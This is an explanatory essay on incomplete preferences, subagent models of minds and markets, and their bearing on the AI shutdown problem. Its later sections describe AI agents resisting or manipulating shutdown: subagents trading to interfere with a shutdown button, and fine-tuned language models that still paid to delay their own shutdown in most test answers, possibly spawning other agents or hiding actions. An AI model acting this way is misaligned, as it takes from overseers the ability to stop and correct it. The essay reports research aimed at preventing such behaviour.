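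Economists mostly hold that real markets have no representative agent. *Why Not Subagents?* asks them, "why aren't you rich yet?", since if gains are going to waste, someone could arrange the missing contracts and charge for the service. Commenters gave a good answer by pointing to costs and private information. Real markets lack many of the claims that a complete market would have, and these gaps may persist without offering anyone an easy profit.

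### The Caprice Rule

In a reply under the post, Thornley agreed with everyone else in the dispute that a committee follows a dominated strategy if it applies its vetoes to one trade at a time without looking ahead. But he pointed out that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow other rules. He proposed one that he called the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions.

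Under the Caprice Rule, an agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Suppose an agent with John's and David's utilities has a mushroom pizza and knows that both offers are coming. It can end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. Pepperoni is better than mushroom by both utility functions, so the agent must accept the first trade. It may then accept or refuse the second. If it decides by tossing a coin, it has the same equal chances of anchovy and pepperoni as under the contract.

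The agent could also keep the anchovy every time, which gives only 1 by John's utility function, compared with 1.5 under vetoes. A single agent loses nothing by this, because it has no preference between that result and the one under vetoes. A real John on a committee would object, and the Caprice Rule already requires him to give up his veto over the first trade. Separate people would therefore need a contract to adopt the rule, although a single agent would not.

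Wentworth and Lorell found it odd that John and David, in their model, ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign a contract. They suggested that the foresight could come from a designer, from evolution, or from the training process that shapes an AI system. Thornley accepted that a designer with foresight might complete the preferences of an agent without it, but he thought this was a different claim from the usual coherence argument, in which agents correct themselves. An agent with foresight can follow the Caprice Rule, while an agent without foresight has no reason to change because it doesn't know what it has missed.

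A commenter answered that selection can penalize losses even if the agent doesn't notice them. This is a fair point about training, but selection against missed gains could also produce agents with more foresight.

Thornley gave a case in which a designer gains nothing by completing preferences. An agent can't compare A with B. In half the situations it will face, picking B would later give it the chance to get an improved A. In the other half, picking A would give it the chance to get an improved B. If an agent without foresight picks A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

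0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first kind of situation comes up 60% of the time, committing the agent to B reduces the figure to 40%. To get any lower, the designer has to give the agent foresight.

### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Wentworth replied that foresight isn't enough, because an agent can think about future trades without knowing which ones it will be offered. When John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. He suspected that the Caprice Rule relies on the small, fully known decision trees that philosophers use as examples.

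Thornley extended the rule to deal with this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pepperoni offer will follow, and the agent predicts that it would accept that offer with probability p. Accepting anchovy now then gives a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and a 1 − 0.5p chance of anchovy, and the agent compares this lottery with keeping the mushroom pizza. Thornley said that if the agent has no preference between them, neither choice is a dominated strategy.

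John's and David's utilities show a problem with this. If p is one half, the lottery is worth 1.5 to John and 2.75 to David, while mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David. The agent has no preference between them, so it may refuse. It could instead have planned to accept the anchovy and then to accept pepperoni whenever someone offered it. That plan is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David, so it is as good as mushroom for John and better for David. Refusing is therefore a dominated strategy, which the agent follows because of what it expects itself to do later. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans rather than treat its later choices as fixed.

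### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, makes this comparison of plans precise. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule in Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent following this rule first eliminates every option it likes less than some other option. It then eliminates every option it considers equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it finds no more to eliminate.

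Bradley's example is a teacher who ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but can't compare Ann with Carol. The rule first eliminates Bob because he ranks below Ann, then eliminates Carol because she ranks equal to Bob. If an agent's preferences are transitive, as a veto committee's are, the second step never removes anything new. Bradley proved that for a finite set of options, the rule always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any loop of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity, so Petersen's results also cover some agents that no veto committee can represent.

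Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At each point the agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

- Strong Maximality permits the plan, given the plans still open to the agent.
- The agent did not earlier have a better plan that met the same standard.

In the egg and album money pump, the first condition permits the final trade because the agent can't compare the egg with the album, but the second forbids it because the agent could have kept the egg and the dollar. The rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less than another option it still has.

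Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality makes an agent invulnerable in finite decision trees, for several ways of planning:

- An agent that makes a new plan at every step is invulnerable when it knows the whole tree. This also holds when chance plays a part, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
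- An agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards is invulnerable even without that condition on probabilities. Strong Maximality alone would not be enough for this agent, which could still miss a sure gain.

The results involving chance also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same, that it has a single set of probabilities, and that it values a plan by averaging over its possible outcomes. For an agent that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, Petersen considers the result immediate and gives no formal proof.

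A decision tree can include uncertainty about which offers will come, and Petersen's proofs don't depend on the tree's size. This answers Wentworth's objection in principle. Comparing every plan in a realistic environment would take an enormous amount of computation, but so would maximizing expected utility perfectly. Petersen traces Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion to their assumptions that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it leaves its default option only for something it prefers. Without these assumptions, an agent can avoid dominated strategies and keep its preference gaps.

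### Whether a single agent would sign

Wentworth thought that if subagents would trade, a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would commit itself to act in the same way, but he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Whether such an agent would see that commitment as a gain depends on how it compares gambles.

In one version of the contract, the pair accepts the pepperoni offer only if it started with anchovy. It then ends with anchovy where it would have had mushroom, and with pepperoni where it would have had anchovy. It has no preference between the old and new result in either case, but its overall chances improve from an even split between mushroom and anchovy to an even split between pepperoni and anchovy.

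In cases like this, two principles conflict. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the principle that an agent must prefer the better chances. Under the rival principle, an agent need not disprefer a gamble that is certain not to give it a result it disprefers. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, a single agent should prefer the contract to acting like a veto committee. But even then it need not prefer the contract to the Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality, because under those rules it would already give up the mushroom pizza when it knows both offers are coming.

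Petersen asked Wentworth for a commitment that the agent itself, not just its negotiating subagents, would strictly prefer over following Dynamic Strong Maximality. Petersen's theorems rule out such a commitment where their assumptions hold. But Wentworth had noticed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent was indifferent between keeping its preferential gaps and completing its preferences. Thornley conceded that this was still a problem. An agent that loses nothing by keeping its gaps may lose nothing by closing them, in which case it has no reason of its own to preserve them.

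## Subagents as a model of human minds and AI systems

Wentworth's 2019 post applied the committee model to people as well as markets. Human choices seem to depend heavily on history, and natural selection works against wasted resources but not against path dependence itself. He therefore proposed that in most situations people behave roughly like a committee of utility maximizers. He thought this gave a theoretical basis to the familiar idea that a mind has parts with competing wants that negotiate over what to do.

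Suppose an AI system could scan every connection in a human brain and calculate the person's preferences from the result. It might find a single general-purpose optimizer, or several with different goals, negotiating with each other. Wentworth expected neither picture to be complete, but he bet that the second would be much closer to the truth.

The bet could fail even if the proposal about behaviour is true, because a lookup table listing the five pizza trades to accept would behave exactly like the two-member pizza committee without having any members.

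### From behaviour to architecture

A commenter under the post worried that if every system can be represented as having a utility function, saying that one does isn't very informative. Likewise, people who say the mind is made of subagents usually mean something more substantial than that its preferences are incomplete.

Wentworth answered that having a utility function is a real constraint, and he compared it to a conservative field in physics. Moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy along every path, so a round trip takes no net energy. Most conceivable fields lack this property. Preferences that run in a circle lack it too, because each step is preferred to the last and yet the steps lead back to the start, so no utility function fits them.

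That answers the charge that utility functions fit everything. It is a weaker defense of subagent models, because a group's behavior depends heavily on how its subagents make decisions. Suppose three subagents rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and decide by majority vote. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle and anyone can money-pump it. When another commenter suggested that the model's results came entirely from the unanimity rule, Wentworth agreed that they came mostly from how the subagents interact.

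Wentworth conjectured, from an argument about evolution, that behaviour like a committee's will generally not evolve without an internal architecture like a committee's. If an organism is already built from subagents, a mutation mostly produces a different arrangement of subagents, which still doesn't waste resources by going in circles. If it's built some other way, its behaviour may happen to match a committee's, but almost any mutation will spoil the match. Evolution therefore has a smoother path to a good design when the parts are agents.

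The argument remains a conjecture, since Wentworth gave no model, simulation or biological case for it. It assumes that mutations rearrange the subagents but leave the veto rule alone. A mutation that replaced unanimity with majority voting could produce circular preferences without changing any subagent. The argument also doesn't support his bet that a scan would find several optimizers, because a single utility maximizer would avoid circular preferences however a mutation changed its goal.

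Biology offers some loose support. *Selection processes for subagents* points out that organisms are modular, with organs and cells that do largely independent jobs. It suggests that the brain might contain cognitive processes with separate objectives, such as acquiring resources or delegating tasks. But a kidney does an independent job without a utility function, so modularity alone doesn't show that the modules are agents.

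### Akrasia

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, arrived at the idea of subagents through psychology and neuroscience a few months before Wentworth's post. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, he explains akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) as disagreement between parts of the mind. One subagent makes ordinary plans, while others, which he calls protectors, exist to prevent a repeat of some past disaster and can override the planning subagent.

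His example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with anyone. One protector makes him say yes to every request. This leaves him overcommitted, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Eric can see that he would be better off saying no, but the part of him that sees this is not in control.

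Sotala connects this to a model of the basal ganglia, a brain region that helps select actions. In that model, different brain systems send bids for or against an action, and a strong bid suppresses the others until one action wins. The bids carry different weights, so a protector can usually defeat the planner without a formal veto. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Sotala said that decisions don't literally need unanimous agreement, but that if you count only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision, the result looks like a committee with vetoes. He called this "a little handwavy".

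The difference between strict vetoes and weighted bids matters for explaining akrasia. Sotala describes someone who has resolved not to look at their phone when bored, resists a growing compulsion, and finally gives in. Under a strict veto rule, the planning subagent would block the move from not looking to looking. Weighted bids easily explain the lapse, because the habit's bid grows until it wins. Vetoes better explain why people stay stuck in an old routine, and Wentworth thought they also fit how people respond when asked to trade off things they hold sacred.

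Sotala's post also quotes a passage from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Minsky once kept himself working by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem. In his terms, the part of him responsible for work used anger to hold off sleep. He added that people who promise themselves a reward for finishing a task don't always keep the bargain. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that a committee will complete its preferences by contract works only if the members can bind themselves. If Minsky is right, human subagents often can't, and gaps in human preferences could last even where a contract would help.

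A critic on LessWrong objected that people are not a fixed committee, because their values change over the years and different preferences become active in different contexts. Sotala's model can account for the second point, since which bid is strongest can change with the situation. For example, a diner's hunger has the strongest bid until a velociraptor comes through the restaurant window. Wentworth's committee, by contrast, has members with fixed utilities and equal vetoes.

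Wentworth's method of splitting states can answer the objection, but it also makes the model harder to test. Suppose someone pays for a tattoo at 20 and pays to remove it at 40. If the states are just "tattoo" and "no tattoo", these choices form a loop. If the states include the person's age, there is no loop, because the person never returns to an earlier state, and a committee can represent the choices. Splitting states in this way could let a committee represent almost any series of choices, however erratic. Testing the model on people would therefore require specifying beforehand which features of a person's history count as part of the state.

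### Why shutdown might need a preference gap

An AI agent can usually do more towards its goal the longer it runs, so it may have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that does useful work without resisting shutdown or trying to cause it.

Complete preferences make this difficult. Suppose an agent wants to make money, so it prefers a long run that earns $2 to one that earns $1. If it is indifferent between the $1 long run and some short run, it must prefer the $2 long run to the short one. So it can be indifferent between the short run and a long run at only one level of earnings. At every other level, it has a reason to delay shutdown or to hasten it.

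Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown. A large enough improvement to one option closes an ordinary gap, like the one between an apple and a banana, but no improvement should close the gap between trajectories of different lengths.

He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to change the odds of when it shuts down. Suppose an agent is summarizing a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the summary will score 3 out of 10, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it will score 9. The agent can cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the effort lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an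 agent that maximizes it will make the change. A neutral agent won't, because the summary gets worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

### Two subagents and a button

Wentworth translated a simplified version of this proposal into two subagents. The "press" subagent always prefers that someone presses the shutdown button, and cares how well things go only if someone does. The "no-press" subagent always prefers that no one presses it, and cares how well things go only if no one does. Together they accept any improvement that doesn't affect whether someone presses the button, and one of them vetoes any change that does.

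His worry was that the two would trade. The system might then cause the button press when that outcome was especially good for the press subagent, and prevent it when the alternative was especially good for the other. A numerical example makes the problem clear. Suppose an agent will face either a busy day or a quiet day, with equal probability:

| | Chance of a button press | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed |
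|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| Quiet day | 10% | 10 | 1 |

On either day, the agent can swap the 90% and the 10%, but it loses half a point each time. The overall chance of a press is 50% whether it always swaps them or never does. If it never swaps them, its average score is 1.9 both when someone presses the button and when nobody does. Always swapping them raises both averages to 8.6. Both subagents gain, so they would agree to interfere with the button every day.

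The example is also a problem for Neutrality. An agent that already knows whether the day is busy or quiet will leave the button alone, because interfering costs half a point whether or not anyone presses it. But an agent that chooses a plan before it knows which kind of day it will be gets a higher average score by interfering, both when the button is pressed and when it isn't, so Neutrality requires it to interfere. This violates the independence axiom, under which an agent that prefers to leave the button alone on each kind of day must also prefer the plan of always leaving it alone.

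So the agent is safe only if it applies Neutrality to each choice as it comes. Yet when Thornley explains how agents with gaps can avoid money pumps, he assumes they make a plan and stick to it. An agent would have to plan ahead to avoid money pumps, but not when applying Neutrality.

### Trammelling

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets an agent with gaps avoid dominated plans. A related concern is that an agent following this rule might lose its gaps in practice as it makes more choices, which Petersen calls trammelling. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers two cases, depending on whether the agent foresees the choices it will face.

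Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent does foresee them, or at least has probabilities for them. This part is a conceptual argument, not a theorem. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule still picked its direction arbitrarily.

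If the agent is surprised by later choices, it can lose some gaps. Suppose it turns down A+, an improved version of A, in order to take B, and then someone unexpectedly offers it A in exchange for B. It has no preference between A and B, but it must refuse, because it could have had A+ earlier. Petersen proves two limits on this effect for decision trees without chance events:

- If no new options appear, the agent loses no gaps.
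- If new options appear, sort all the options into groups so that the agent can compare any two in the same group and none in different groups. The agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. (This assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive.)

Only the best options in each group survive. In Thornley's proposal, each shutdown time forms a group, so the agent would keep its preferential gaps between the best trajectories of each length, where Thornley wants them.

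Wentworth replied that Petersen had defined the problem away. On his reading, all the trammelling would happen at the outset, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent would act as though its preferences were complete. It might choose a plan in which the button is pressed or one in which it isn't, and then stop its operators from changing the result.

Petersen answered that the key is the agent's initial lack of preference, which gives it no reason to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. Thornley's other conditions are supposed to stop it from picking a shutdown time arbitrarily and enforcing it. Wentworth then restated his question in terms of behaviour. A safe agent should refuse to spend resources on causing or preventing a button press, but should still spend them to improve the outcome whether or not the button is pressed. He asked whether a capable agent following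 Petersen's rule would keep acting this way in a rich environment. Petersen said he had not yet worked out how his rule combines with Thornley's conditions, but thought his limits on trammelling were grounds for optimism.

Another commenter made the point with a simpler choice. An agent can take A, or take B and later swap it for A+, an improved version of A. It can't compare B with either A or A+. Petersen's rule forbids ending up with A, so the agent must start by taking B. The commenter concluded that if B involves a button press and A doesn't, the agent will reliably bring about the press on the way to something better. Petersen replied that the agent may still finish with either B or A+, so it doesn't prefer one to the other. Both are right, but the commenter's point is the one that matters for safety, since operators care about what the agent does to the button along the way. The same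 problem arises when chance is involved, as in the example of the busy and quiet days, where the rule forbids always leaving the button alone because both subagents do better under another plan.

In his 2025 paper, Thornley departs from Wentworth's picture in two ways. He defines a lack of preference as choosing at random between two options rather than keeping whatever one has, partly because some choices have no obvious status quo. He also says that his agents' preferences are complete in deployment, where a stronger form of Neutrality has the agent maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different shutdown times. This is roughly how a person might act if they were certain that nothing they did could affect their chance of dying. Wentworth had thought that refusing to pay to switch between two options in either direction would reveal a gap in an agent's preferences,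 but Thornley's agent would refuse even though its preferences are complete.

### Training agents to be neutral

The training method follows from Thornley's definition. An agent faces the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and it earns less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. It can't alternate between lengths without that memory, so the best policy is to choose a length at random and then do the task as well as possible within that length. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid.

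Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their grids contain a button that delays shutdown. They scored each agent from 0, for always choosing the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, for an even split between lengths. On new grids, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length about four times in five.

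The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available within their chosen length, against 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. This measure favors them, however. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the standard measure would be the expected number of coins. An agent that is equally likely to choose a short run with one coin or a long run with four gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure, but collects only 2.5 coins on average.

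The team also fine-tuned language models. In October 2026 they reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their earlier results, so they reran the experiments with larger models and shuffled options. The revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four open-weight models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The team trained them on 2,048 prompts, most of which let the models choose between early and late shutdown and between better and worse work.

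Before this training, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.23 for evenness on new kinds of task. They nearly always chose the same shutdown time when given the same prompt, so by Thornley's definition they already had preferences about when to shut down. Training raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.88, and the models still almost always chose the better work.

A harder test was whether they would also stop paying to influence shutdown, which the training prompts never asked about. The researchers used 500 prompts like the legal summary, where delaying shutdown makes the work worse at either time but raises the expected score. They then added 300 prompts on which the expected gain was small. The table gives the percentage of answers that paid to delay shutdown:

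| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

Training for random choice could have made the models more random about everything, which would also pull these figures towards 50%. But noise alone can't explain why two of them fell below 50% on the small-gain test. The models also still chose sensibly in other cases, influencing shutdown in at least 95% of answers when this improved the work at one time or both and harmed it at neither.

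The method therefore moves models toward neutrality, but a neutral agent would never pay to change the odds of different shutdown times, and on the main test every model still did so in at least about two thirds of its answers. A model can learn to choose at random between shutdown times without learning to leave the odds alone. The prompts also present one choice at a time, so they don't test whether a model would interfere with shutdown as part of a longer plan, which was Wentworth's worry.

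The training also doesn't rule out subagents in a more literal sense. In a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal conceded that POST alone would not stop an agent from creating other agents if doing so helped with its task no matter when shutdown came. He expected exact copies to be neutral too, and thought people would probably notice because the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing. This depends on how well the training works, since an agent that still gives something up to delay its own shutdown might also do so to hide its actions.
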